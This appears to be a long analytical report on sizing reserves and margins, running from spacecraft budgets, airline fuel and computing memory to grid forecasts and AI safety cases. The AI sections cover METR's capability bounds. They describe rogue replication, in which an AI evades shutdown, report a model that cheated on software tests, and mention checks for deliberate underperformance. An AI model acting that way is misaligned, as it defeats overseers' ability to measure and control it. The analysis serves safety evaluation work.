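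The saying doesn't always hold. MAVEN, a Mars orbiter, cost about $35 million less than its baseline, according to GAO. IMAP had $22.2 million of its development reserve left at launch, which NASA moved into the mission's operations budget. A little over half covered cost increases the project had already identified in operations, and the rest went into the operations reserve. NASA still allocated all of the money, but the project didn't spend it on development just because it was available. Extra spending isn't always wasteful, since another month of testing may prevent a failure.

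### Forecasting from past projects

In reference-class forecasting, a planner starts from the results of similar past projects instead of adding up tasks. The planner works out how far each project overran its estimate and applies that spread to the new project's estimate. This accounts for forgotten parts and changed requirements without anyone having to list them, because the past projects had them too.

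A new mission estimated at $100 million would cost $176 million on average, judging by the ten missions in the study by Freaner and colleagues. The planner would need about $219 million for an 80% chance of having enough.

They tried a version of this on STEREO. With the usual range of mass uncertainty, from 10% below the estimate to 30% above, an early cost model gave only a 19% chance that STEREO would cost more than it did. With ranges taken from the ten missions, the chance rose to 42%, so the actual cost no longer looked unusually high. But STEREO was one of the ten missions, so its growth had helped set the wider ranges. A fair test would use a mission from outside the group.

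The result depends heavily on the comparison group. The same $100 million estimate would become $127 million if the planner used the 40-mission study, and a planner who thinks a new spacecraft is as routine as an aircraft would allow very little growth in its mass. People who want a low number can argue for a favourable group, so optimism can move from the estimate to the choice of group.

If people spend the larger budget, forecasts could become more accurate while projects become steadily more expensive. Suppose planners raise every estimate by 27% to match past overruns, and project teams spend the increase and then overrun the new budget slightly. The next forecast will be based on those results, so it will be higher again.

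### Reserves that change the need

The amount of propellant a satellite carries doesn't affect whether its rocket releases it 10 km too low. Navigators can still adjust how much propellant they use, as Cassini's did when they skipped burns to save it, but they can't change an error that has already happened. By contrast, reserves of mass and money can create some of the need they later cover, because designers with 30 kg to spare may choose a heavier, cheaper structure, and managers with spare money may approve another instrument.

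If a satellite has a 30% mass allowance and grows by 30%, its final mass doesn't show whether the allowance was necessary. With a 20% allowance, the designers might have kept growth to 20%, perhaps by paying for lighter materials, or the satellite might have become too heavy for its rocket.

Tight limits can also hide growth. Three of the ten NASA missions dropped instruments or technologies during development, including the asteroid probe Dawn, which lost two instruments. Their recorded growth excludes what the dropped equipment would have added.

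The same problem makes it hard to judge the 70% policy by its overruns. Auditors measure overruns from the baseline, which the policy raised. A project that would have overrun a budget set at 20% confidence can finish within one set at 70% while costing just as much, and it may cost more if its managers spend the difference. *The Efficacy of NASA's Joint Confidence Level Policy* (Prince, 2019) compares cost and schedule growth in missions approved before and after the change. That comparison can show whether the estimates improved, but to find out whether the larger budgets made missions more expensive, one would have to compare the final costs of similar missions.

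## Reserving capacity when running short costs more than waste

Project managers often spend spare money, but spare jet fuel or computer memory usually goes unused. Even so, when running short is worse than having too much, a sensible planner reserves more than the expected need and has some left over nearly every time.

### The best size for a reserve

Suppose each missing unit of a resource costs S and each unused unit costs W. A planner has reserved R units and is deciding whether to add one more. If F(R) is the probability that the need is R or less, the extra unit will go unused with probability F(R), at a cost of W. With probability 1 − F(R) it will be needed, and it will save S. Adding it is worthwhile as long as

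S × (1 − F(R)) > W × F(R)

As R grows, the left side shrinks and the right side grows. The best reserve is where they are equal:

F(R) = S / (S + W)

So the planner should reserve enough to cover the need in a share S/(S + W) of cases. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who decides each morning how many papers to buy. The table applies the rule to the lognormal need from the start of the report, which has a median of 100 units, a mean of 105 and a log standard deviation of 0.3.

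| Cost of a missing unit, relative to an unused one | Best percentile | Best reserve | Chance of running short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 100 | 1 in 2 |
| 5 | 83rd | 134 | 1 in 6 |
| 20 | 95th | 165 | 1 in 21 |
| 100 | 99th | 201 | 1 in 101 |
| 2,500 | 99.96th | 273 | 1 in 2,501 |

If an unused unit costs $1 and a missing unit costs $20, as in the row with a 20-to-1 cost ratio, a planner who reserves the mean need of 105 units will lose $262 on average, mostly through shortages. Reserving 165 units cuts the average loss to $84.

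The rule sets the right reserve only if the person applying it bears the full cost of both shortage and waste. Suppose that person takes the full blame for a shortage but bears only a tenth of the cost of waste. The ratio of shortage cost to waste cost is then 200 for them instead of 20, so they reserve 217 units, the 99.5th percentile. The organisation's average loss rises to $114, over a third more than necessary. Someone who bears none of the cost of waste has no reason to limit the reserve at all.

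But $114 is still far below $262, so an organisation that can't fix its planners' incentives is better off with planners who are this overcautious than with planners who aim for the average.

### How much fuel airlines load

US rules require a domestic airliner to carry enough fuel to reach its destination, continue to an alternate airport if the weather requires one, and then fly for another 45 minutes. Dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground, can add more. At some airlines, their software calculates a suggested amount from similar flights over the past year. The software's 99% value is the extra fuel that would have let 99% of those flights land without using the 45-minute reserve.

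Ryerson, Hansen and colleagues (2015) measured the cost of unused fuel in *Landing on empty*. A major US airline gave them records of about 570,000 domestic flights between June 2012 and May 2013, including how much fuel dispatchers had loaded in each category. Unused fuel stays in the tank for the next flight, so most of its cost is the fuel burned to carry it. The researchers estimated this by simulating different aircraft at different weights and distances. In the simulations, most aircraft burned about one extra pound of fuel to carry ten pounds for 2,000 miles.

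They found that carrying all the fuel left at landing accounted for 4.48% of an average flight's consumption. That figure includes the compulsory reserve, and an airline could save the full 4.48% only by knowing each flight's exact need before take-off. Carrying fuel above the 99% value, or for alternate airports that the rules didn't require, accounted for 1.04%. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Should Maximum Contingency Fuel be Regulated for U.S. Civil Aviation?* puts the cost of carrying this extra fuel at $51.7 million a year for the one airline. Three quarters of the airline's flights carried at least 13 minutes of fuel above the 99% value.

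The extra 13 minutes of fuel may still be worth carrying, because the researchers estimate that diverting to another airport costs about $25,000. At the average fuel weights in a later study, that fuel weighs about 1,200 pounds. Carrying it for 2,000 miles burns about 120 pounds, worth about $58 at the prices the airline paid, so it pays for itself if it prevents one diversion in about 430 flights. With only the 99% value on board, one flight in 100 would use some of its reserve, so the extra fuel is worth carrying if it prevents a diversion on about a quarter of those flights.

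The dispute is about what happens when a flight starts to use its reserve. Dispatchers treat the 45-minute reserve as fuel that must not be used, and virtually all flights land with it intact. If flights could safely use some of it on rare occasions, the fuel above the 99% value would be worth much less. Ryerson and colleagues suggest that the US Federal Aviation Administration explain how airlines could do this.

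Kang (2017), in *Changing Fuel Loading Behavior to Improve Airline Fuel Efficiency*, uses the newsvendor rule in reverse to infer how dispatchers weigh the two costs. At a major US airline, the fuel they added covered the difference between planned and actual consumption on 99.96% of flights. If they knew the odds and aimed for that percentile on every flight, they were treating a missing minute of fuel as about 2,500 times as costly as a spare one. (The rule is only approximate here, because a diversion costs much the same whether a flight is one minute short or ten.)

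But dispatchers probably didn't know the odds that well, and they rarely trusted the software's suggestions. Kang also found that dispatchers who were detail-oriented or cared about conservation were likely to load less fuel. So some of the extra fuel seems to depend on who plans the flight, which is hard to justify by the cost of a diversion.

Kang estimates that carrying unused fuel beyond the compulsory reserve cost six US airlines $1.16 billion in 2012. One of the six accounts for about half of this, and its aircraft arrived with more than twice as much fuel on average as those of any other. The estimate is rough because Kang had to calculate the fuel on arrival from the weights of the aircraft and their loads. Detailed data from one airline suggested that its aircraft were several thousand pounds heavier than he had assumed. If the same was true of the six airlines' aircraft, they arrived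 with less fuel than he calculated.

### Why pilots and dispatchers want more

A low tank usually leads to an early diversion, which Ryerson and colleagues describe as costly but not inherently dangerous, although running out of fuel in the air could be catastrophic. A better reason to carry extra fuel is that a statistical average may miss something a pilot can see, such as a storm forecast for the arrival time. *Flight Time Prediction for Fuel Loading Decisions with a Deep Learning Approach* (Zhu and Li, 2020) traces much of the excess fuel to a few past flights with long delays. But extra fuel is meant for flights like those, so a planner who ignored them would set the reserve too low.

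*Contingency Fuel Prediction with Explainable Machine Learning for Airline Operations* (Lothaller, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives the pilots some support. It studies a major European airline whose statistical method for contingency fuel dates from 1986. The method assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which isn't true on every route, and accounts for weather only indirectly. It can also discard past flights with unusually high fuel use as outliers.

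They compared this method with a machine-learning model trained on flights from 2023 and 2024. The model predicts an upper percentile of fuel need from the flight plan, the weather forecast and the route's history. The table below shows how often flights from January to April 2025 needed more contingency fuel than each bound provided.

| Bound | Nominal rate of exceedances | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
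| Airline's method, 90% | 10% | 3.3% |
| Airline's method, 95% | 5% | 2.2% |
| Airline's method, 99% | 1% | 0.6% |
| New model, 97.8% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| New model, 98.8% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| New model, 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The airline's bounds were too cautious on average, despite their crude assumptions. One reason may be that the old method predicts only errors in trip fuel, while the test counts everything that affects the fuel left at landing. The new model's bounds were too low, and flights exceeded the highest one more than twice as often as they should have. An airline that relied on the model's percentages would run short more often than it intended.

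Even so, with a suitable percentile, the model matched the old method's safety record while cutting the fuel burned to carry excess contingency fuel by about 11%. Alternatively, the airline could have burned as much as before and had 22% fewer flights use the fuel meant for reaching their alternate airport. The fuel saving was worth only about $162,000 over the four months, or roughly $2 a flight.

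A planner can therefore reduce leftovers in two ways. Choosing a lower percentile saves fuel but causes more shortages. A better forecast narrows the range of possible needs, so a smaller reserve covers the same percentile. Kang estimates that better predictions could save his airline $61.5 million a year at the same level of safety.

### Reserved memory in computing clusters

Google's engineers face a similar choice when they run a program on the company's shared computers. They set a limit on the memory and processor time that each copy of the program may use, and for important services Google reserves the full amount. The system may shut down a copy that exceeds its memory limit, but it usually only slows one that exceeds its processor limit.

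In *Autopilot*, Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020) describe a system that sets these limits automatically from past use. They sampled 20,000 programs and measured what share of the reserved memory went unused, taking each program's use at the 95th percentile of the day. When engineers set the limits by hand, an average of 60% went unused for programs with strictly enforced limits and 46% for programs allowed to exceed them when the machine had spare memory. With Autopilot, the average was 31% or 23%, depending on which of two methods it used.

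In the sample, 10,000 programs with manual limits left the equivalent of 12,000 machines' memory unused, compared with under 500 machines' worth for the 10,000 on Autopilot. Part of that gap comes from differences between the programs, because Google had already moved many small ones to Autopilot. A better comparison follows 500 programs that switched in the same month. Their average unused share fell from 75% to 20%, and the number of days on which a program ran out of memory, added up across all 500, fell from 348 to 48. These figures leave out programs that engineers tried and failed to move, but Rzadca and colleagues say there were few.

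Google charges its teams for the memory they reserve, whether or not they use it, and caps their total reservations. Rzadca and colleagues report that this had only a limited effect on waste, because running short hurt a team much more than reserving less helped it. Changing a limit by hand also takes about half an hour, and engineers changed the limits on those 10,000 programs only 334 times in a month. Some of the unused memory was probably left over from old decisions that nobody had revisited, so it is weak evidence of how cautious engineers were.

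Autopilot's settings follow the logic of S/(S + W). It bases the processor limit on average use for background work that can tolerate a slowdown, and on the 90th or 95th percentile of use for services that have to answer users quickly. For memory, where a shortage can shut a program down, it uses the 98th percentile or the highest recent use, then adds a safety margin of 10 to 15%.

Unused memory can also hide faults. When Autopilot tightened the memory limit on one program, the program kept running out of memory. Its engineers blamed Autopilot for weeks before they found a bug that occasionally wrote data to the wrong place. In another case, a new version of a program with a manual limit slowly used up its memory. An engineer raised the limit about two hours after the first alarm. More spare memory would have given the team longer to find the leak, but it might have delayed the alarm.

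### Memory for a language model's answers

A computer running a language model has to store intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the conversation, and nobody knows beforehand how long an answer will be. Suppose the longest permitted answer is 2,000 tokens and the average is 300. If the computer reserves room for 2,000 every time, it leaves an average of 85% of that space unused and can serve far fewer people at once.

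PagedAttention, a method published in 2023, allocates memory in small blocks as each answer grows, so short answers leave room for long ones. If too many answers run long at once, the computer can pause some of them and resume later. A shortage therefore causes only a delay and some repeated work, so reserving memory for the worst case makes little sense.

### Electricity requested for data centres

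Grid planners have to estimate how much of the electricity that developers request will ever be used. In Texas, requests have grown much faster than actual use. Henry's *Large Load Update* reports that the demand under study from large new customers rose from just under 72 gigawatts (GW) to over 200 GW in 11 months. Data centres and cryptocurrency mines accounted for over 80% of the requests. By June 2026 the total was more than 450 GW, according to ERCOT (2026), which runs most of the state's grid. The highest demand the grid has ever met is 85.5 GW.

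In its report for April, ERCOT (2026) counted only 5.9 GW of large customers already running, with another 3.2 GW approved but not yet operating. Even the 5.9 GW overstates what these customers draw at once, because it is the sum of each customer's highest use to date, and those peaks may have come at different times.

Many of the projects aren't due to open until 2028 or later, so it would be wrong to conclude that only about 1% of the requested power will be used. A fair test would measure power use only at the projects that should have opened by now.

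ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) describes two ways to count requests from computing projects. The first would take the capacity that developers had expected to connect by 1 March 2026, find the share that did, and apply that rate to later requests. For example, if developers had expected 10 GW by that date and 4 GW had connected, planners would count 40% of each new request. The second, Batch Zero, sorts requests by how far each project has progressed and counts mature, fully studied projects at their full amount.

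ERCOT recommended Batch Zero, partly because it would lead directly to a plan for new power lines. Batch Zero also involves assessing each project separately, whereas a single connection rate applies equally to a finished building and a speculative application. A project that is six months late would count as a failure under that rate, although the grid may soon have to supply it. But Batch Zero has no record yet, while the connection rate starts from what earlier applicants did.

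The choice matters because the unadjusted forecast puts peak demand in 2032 at about 368 GW, which ERCOT says is probably more than will materialise. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* reports that over 250 GW of that demand comes from large projects. Texas Scorecard reports that submissions from Oncor, one of the state's utilities, reach about 110 GW by 2032, more than the whole grid has ever supplied.

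If only a tenth of the 250 GW appears and the rest of the forecast is right, the peak will be about 143 GW, two thirds above the record. If half appears, it will be about 243 GW. Even if planners discount the requests heavily, they may still have a lot to build. A small error in the discount also changes the forecast peak by the output of many power stations.

Developers have good reasons to request more capacity than they expect to use. A developer considering three sites might apply at all three, and other customers may end up paying for lines to the two it abandons. A larger deposit would make the developer pay more of the cost of waste, but it could also drive away small firms with serious plans.

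Grid planners should also plan for more than average demand, since a shortage of electricity costs far more than a spare power line. They need to discount developers' requests to a realistic forecast first, and then add a reserve for the uncertainty in that forecast. If they skip the discount, the reserve comes on top of the padding already in the requests.

### When everyone needs the reserve at once

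As with Cassini's burns, a shared reserve for many independent needs can be much smaller than the sum of separate reserves. Suppose 100 programs each use 10 gigabytes (GB) of memory on average, with a standard deviation of 2 GB. Reserving enough for each program to cover its own use 95% of the time takes 1,329 GB in total, but a shared pool needs only 1,033 GB to cover their combined use 95% of the time.

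Suppose some event raises the average need of every program by 10%. If each program has its own limit, about one in eight exceeds it. If the programs share a pool, a shortage that was expected one day in twenty becomes almost certain, and the pool is about 67 GB short. The planner could not have foreseen this from past records unless a similar event had already happened.

Rzadca and colleagues mention that some operators promise programs more memory or processor time than their machines have, assuming the programs won't all need it at once. Occasional slowdowns are acceptable for background work, but users waiting on a service can face much longer delays, which would come when the service is busiest.

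Aircraft can't share fuel in the air, so each one has to carry its own reserve. A storm over one city can send many flights to the same alternate airport, and fuel planned for one ordinary diversion may not cover the wait to land.

The same problem limits how far Google can cut its spare memory. Many of its services run in several clusters so that if one fails, the others can take over its users. The surviving clusters then need far more memory than they used the day before. A system that sets limits from recent use would cut this spare memory as waste, so Autopilot lets engineers raise a program's limits to keep it.

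## Capability margins in AI safety cases

Grid planners can measure how much power a data centre draws once it opens. A developer who argues that an AI model is too weak to cause a catastrophe has no such reading to wait for, so the argument has to rest on tests and forecasts. It goes in five steps:

1. The developer names a harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid.
2. It estimates how much ability the harm requires, which gives the capability threshold.
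3. Testers measure the model, with strong elicitation.
4. They add an allowance for ability the tests missed and for progress before the next round of tests.
5. They compare the total with the threshold. If it is lower, the developer concludes that the harm is out of reach for now.

Only some of these steps lean towards caution. The allowance in step 4 deliberately raises the estimate of ability. Weak elicitation in step 3 lowers it, but test tasks are tidier than real work, which can make a model look stronger than it is. The threshold in step 2 could be wrong in either direction, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to check it against.

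### METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025, METR made this argument about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, and gave enough numbers for others to check it later. METR considered two developments that it sees as steps towards AI systems taking control from people. One was AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast. The other was "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires the resources it needs to run independently of people and evades attempts to shut it down. Both could happen inside a company before it releases a model, so METR tried to bound what OpenAI might develop over the next six months.

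METR measures ability by *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It is not how long the model works. METR (2026) points out that models usually finish much faster than people when they succeed. The testers gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 170 tasks, mostly in software, and fitted a curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly p falls as t increases.

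The result was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 to 350 minutes. METR then looked for ways it might have underestimated the figure.

| What METR changed | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 h 42 min |
| Left out seven tasks that looked faulty | 3 h 28 min |
| Counted cheating as success | about 3 h 50 min |
| Both of these | about 5 h 15 min |
| Ran the model in OpenAI's own Codex software | under 1 h |

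The Codex figure comes from a slightly different set of tasks, so the comparison is rough. Still, a tester using only Codex would have reported a horizon less than half as long, and the model would have seemed much further from being dangerous.

Part of the case relies on OpenAI's statements to METR, which METR did not verify. OpenAI said that it had not suppressed the model's abilities or trained it directly to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had shared any tools known to improve performance drastically. METR also read 81 transcripts for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming and found none, though it calls this evidence weak.

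### The six-month bound

METR projected ability forward by resampling its data many times. Each sample gave a time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a growth rate for OpenAI's models. METR started the growth 60 days early, in case OpenAI had been using an equally capable model in-house, and took the 97.5th percentile of the results for each future date. This gave an upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most other methods would give bounds below 20 hours. These estimates assumed no algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing power.

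METR sampled the horizon and the growth rate together, which avoided combining a worst-case growth rate with a worst-case starting point. The bound was still fairly pessimistic. Even with the 60-day head start, OpenAI would have had to double the horizon about every 90 days to get from 2 hours 42 minutes to 13 hours 25 minutes by mid-April. Starting from the top of the interval, at 5 hours 50 minutes, doubling about every 170 days would have been enough.

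METR's assessment of GPT-5 earlier that year covered "incremental" development, which METR defined as a gain in ability no greater than the one from OpenAI's previous model, o3, to GPT-5. A bigger jump would have fallen outside the definition, so it could hardly have counted against the forecast. METR recognised this circularity and switched to calendar time, which was an improvement because a bound with a date can be proved wrong.

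The weakest step is the comparison with the threshold. METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon was too short for either danger, but it did not say what horizon would be long enough. Instead it argued from reliability. If people have to review what the AI writes, and review takes a tenth as long as writing it themselves, they can work at most ten times faster, even if the AI writes instantly. METR thought detailed review probably takes longer than that in at least some areas, so a tenfold speed-up would require AI whose work needs very little checking. It expected models to keep failing more than 20% of day-long tasks over the next six months.

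That is a sensible argument, but it doesn't quantify the margin, because it compares a bound of 13 or 20 hours with a judgement.

### What happened by the spring of 2026

These are METR's figures for later models:

| Model | Developer | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | about 6 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | March 2026 | about 5.7 h |
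| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | tested March 2026 | at least 16 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | June 2026 | 11.3 to over 270 h |

On these figures, OpenAI's models stayed well inside the bound that covered them. Neither GPT-5.2 nor GPT-5.4 reached half of 13 hours 25 minutes. METR's page for new measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists GPT-5.5 among the models without a measurement.

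GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the six months were over, and its horizon figure is barely usable anyway. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model cheated more than any other public model METR had tested. Its horizon depends on how the testers score those attempts, and METR considers none of the values reliable. The scoring choice changes the horizon by a factor of 24, compared with about 1.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

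Claude Mythos Preview passed 13 hours 25 minutes within the six months. Because it was Anthropic's model, it did not exceed the bound METR had stated. But anyone who had applied that bound to the whole industry would apparently have been wrong.

The doubt arises because METR had changed the test. In January, METR (2026) replaced the 170 tasks with a set of 228, raising the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model was the same. Scaling the bound by the same percentage would raise it to 20.8 hours. In March METR also fixed an error that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20%, and taking off the full 20% would leave 16.6 hours. But the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had risen only 11% with the new tasks, which would put the scaled bound at 14.9 hours. Whether "at least 16 hours" exceeds the bound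 therefore depends on which model is used for the conversion.

The question remained open even with the new tasks. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite.

The suite measures horizons at an 80% success rate better than 50% horizons because they are shorter. METR had expected them to be about four times shorter, so the 13-hour bound corresponds to an 80% bound of about 3 hours 20 minutes. The strongest model, Mythos Preview, had a measured 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, just within the projection.

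None of this shows that the bound was too high, because a calibrated 97.5% bound should hold 39 times out of 40 and this is only one case. The case is slightly more informative about the whole industry than about OpenAI, because the strongest model came close to the bound or passed it, whereas a typical outcome would have been far below it.

### Measuring near the edge of the test

Testers can estimate a model's time horizon precisely only if the test includes many tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 failed few of the tasks it was given. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that METR's interval for the model's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours.

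Within that interval, the estimate depends heavily on the analyst's choices. In a March review, METR (2026) tried several reasonable alternatives, and most lowered the figure for Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Using only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
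| Private tasks, with the correction | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, the model's horizon falls even though it is given credit for easy tasks it had failed. A few failures on very short tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which kept it above 50% at longer task lengths, where there are few tasks to constrain it.

Errors in task lengths can also make a model look more capable than it is. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. For 26 of the 31 longest tasks, it had only researchers' guesses. The tasks rated longest are probably rated that way partly because someone overestimated them, so a model that solves them gets too much credit. METR's correction for this is very uncertain, and the right reduction for the strongest models could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

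In a safety case, overestimating a model's ability errs on the side of caution, but it complicates the comparison with the November bound. These errors hardly affected models as weak as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but probably inflated the later values, so part of the apparent growth from 3 hours to 12 or 16 hours may come from the method.

The flat curve also makes a threshold in hours less meaningful than it looks. Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. On that curve it would complete 42% of tasks that take a person 20 hours, compared with 50% for a model with a 20-hour horizon. Someone bent on harm could also try more than once, and three independent attempts at 42% would have about an 80% chance of at least one success. In practice repetition helps less, because a model tends to either succeed consistently at a given task or fail consistently. GPT-5 always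 succeeded at a third of the tasks that take about two hours and always failed at another third.

When a test runs out of hard tasks, something else has to carry the argument. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy by February 2026. Anthropic therefore based its judgement that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers mainly on a survey of 16 members of staff. They may well have been right, but a survey gives no distance from a threshold, and the people answering it worked for the company that wanted to release the model. (A developer who cannot rule out a danger can still apply safeguards as a precaution.)

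METR has since built harder tests, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues used on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff found useful. Tests of this kind can measure further gains in capability, but people have to score them, so they are slower to run and harder to repeat.

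### Whether AI reached the danger level

The record of time horizons does not show whether METR was right that the following six months would be low-risk, because a model can exceed a projection without being dangerous, or become dangerous while staying within it if the threshold was wrong.

The best evidence on AI research comes from an 11-week METR investigation at Anthropic, published in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI.

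Taken literally, 12 is above METR's tenfold danger level. But it comes from interviews and informal polls, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. The two figures could both be roughly right, because AI may speed up some work and leave the rest alone. If it made about half of the work 12 times as fast and did nothing for the other half, the whole would go 1.9 times as fast. (The baselines differ as well. The staff compared themselves with having no AI, while the 1.9 compares progress with a period when Anthropic's researchers already used it.)

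This does not contradict METR's November 2025 forecast, which concerned OpenAI and covered the six months to May 2026. Anthropic finished training the internal models behind these figures later, between July and October. But the investigation does suggest that such a margin can be short-lived, since a tenfold gain looked far off in late 2025 and researchers at one company were claiming it a year later.

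Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic seems to have already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions match his own but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the work. In his statement, carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report on how the company measures up to its policy. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusions from its evidence.

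There is less evidence about rogue replication. AI agents were behind several widely reported hacking incidents in 2026. Replication would involve breaking into computers, but a system would also have to pay for its computing and keep people from shutting it down, and a hack does not show that it could do either.

### Forecasts that came in low

The allowance for progress depends on a forecast of the trend, and several such forecasts have been too low. They were central forecasts, which actual results should exceed about half the time, so exceeding one is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than exceeding a 97.5% bound.

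The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, first estimated that models' ability at cyberattack tasks doubled every eight months. It later revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then improved even faster. Over six months, ability would grow by a factor of 1.7 at the slower of the two estimated rates and 2.4 at the faster. If a safety case allowed for only six months of growth at the slower rate, models improving at the faster rate would have exceeded that allowance in about three and a half months.

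METR's own trend also sped up. Since 2024, the horizon had doubled every 109 days on the old tasks and every 89 days on the new ones. The 89-day pace is almost exactly what OpenAI would have needed to reach the bound from the measured starting point. So by January, METR's central estimate for the industry was growth that it had treated in November as close to the worst case. Some of the speed-up is an artefact of the new tasks, which lowered the scores of two old versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those of recent models.

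People have also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, found that the median expert underestimates progress on AI benchmarks. The blogger thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, but METR found a factor of nearly 2. METR's investigators had not expected much acceleration either.

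These misses are not independent, because one surprisingly fast year would produce all of them, just as one wrong assumption about flybys could have shifted every forecast for Cassini's clean-up burns. The misses are a reason to widen the allowance for progress, but they are weak evidence of how much.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmarks contain a bigger error, in the opposite direction. Testers favour tasks that a computer can score, and these leave out most of the complications of real work. He cites OpenAI's internal data from June to October 2026. In that data, the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

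METR had relied on the same gap in November 2025, when it treated its test results as a rough upper bound on real ability. Its reason was that AI agents that solved hour-long coding problems also made catastrophic mistakes when they ran a vending machine or organised a party. In early 2025, METR had found that AI gave experienced programmers little or no benefit. Naam's evidence therefore supports METR's low-risk judgement more than it undermines it.

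The gap between benchmark scores and performance on messier real tasks may not protect against every harm. Real research is messy partly because nobody knows for months whether an idea was good. An attacker who tries to break into a computer finds out immediately whether it worked, so hacking is much closer to the tasks models do best. A developer who lowers capability estimates because real tasks are messier than benchmarks should probably do so for research but not for hacking.

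### How sure a developer can be

An argument from inability can easily imply a yearly risk of catastrophe below one in ten million, the objective in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, if every step is right. But if there is a 1% chance that some step is wrong, and the yearly risk would then be one in 1,000, the overall risk is at least one in 100,000, a hundred times the objective. To meet the objective, the developer would have to be at least 99.99% sure of its own argument.

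The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, claims that companies' safety frameworks imply an unreasonable degree of confidence. This seems right for a model near the capability threshold. Nobody can be 99.99% sure about the ability of a model whose measured horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. The claim is less convincing for a model far below the threshold, which would still be below it even if testers had underestimated its ability by a factor of ten. That margin shrinks as models improve, so the objection gets stronger.

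Other critics say that strict safety cases are unattainable, or too conservative to be useful. If no developer can meet a standard, companies under commercial pressure may drop it instead of stopping development. That worry about companies' behavior is fair, but it has no bearing on the size of the risk. A developer that cannot show that the risk is below one in ten million could still report the limit it can show, perhaps one in 1,000, and let others decide whether that is acceptable.

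Feakins and colleagues approach the problem from safety engineering, where assessing confidence in a case is standard practice. They object to one published argument about cyberattacks because it bases the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel attack directly on test evidence, without explaining why the evidence supports the claim. In a margin argument, the missing reasoning is mostly step 2, the explanation of why a given score falls short of the capability needed to cause the harm.

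Feakins and colleagues also describe two criticisms from AI researchers. Greenblatt holds that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that developers might stop testing once they have one compelling case. Feakins and colleagues reply that engineers already know this failure as "paper safety", where a case becomes a document that approves a decision already made. They propose gathering evidence from the start of development until the system is retired, and revising the case throughout.

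A safety case that began before training would have included a record of the training data, which METR could have checked when it evaluated Opus 4.6. The model did far better than its predecessor on a few research tasks that METR had published, and these were largely why its time horizon dropped by 40% when METR counted only private tasks. If Anthropic had trained the model on the published tasks, the high score would have been little evidence of its ability. METR had to ask Anthropic whether it had done so, and Anthropic said that it had not.

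## Deployment margins: precautionary safeguards and forecast failure rates

If a developer can't show that a model is safely below a capability threshold, it can still release the model by treating it as if it had reached the threshold and applying the safeguards promised for that level. This is called *precautionary classification*. The safeguards provide the margin, so the estimate of the model's ability can stay uncertain.

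### Acting as if the threshold were reached

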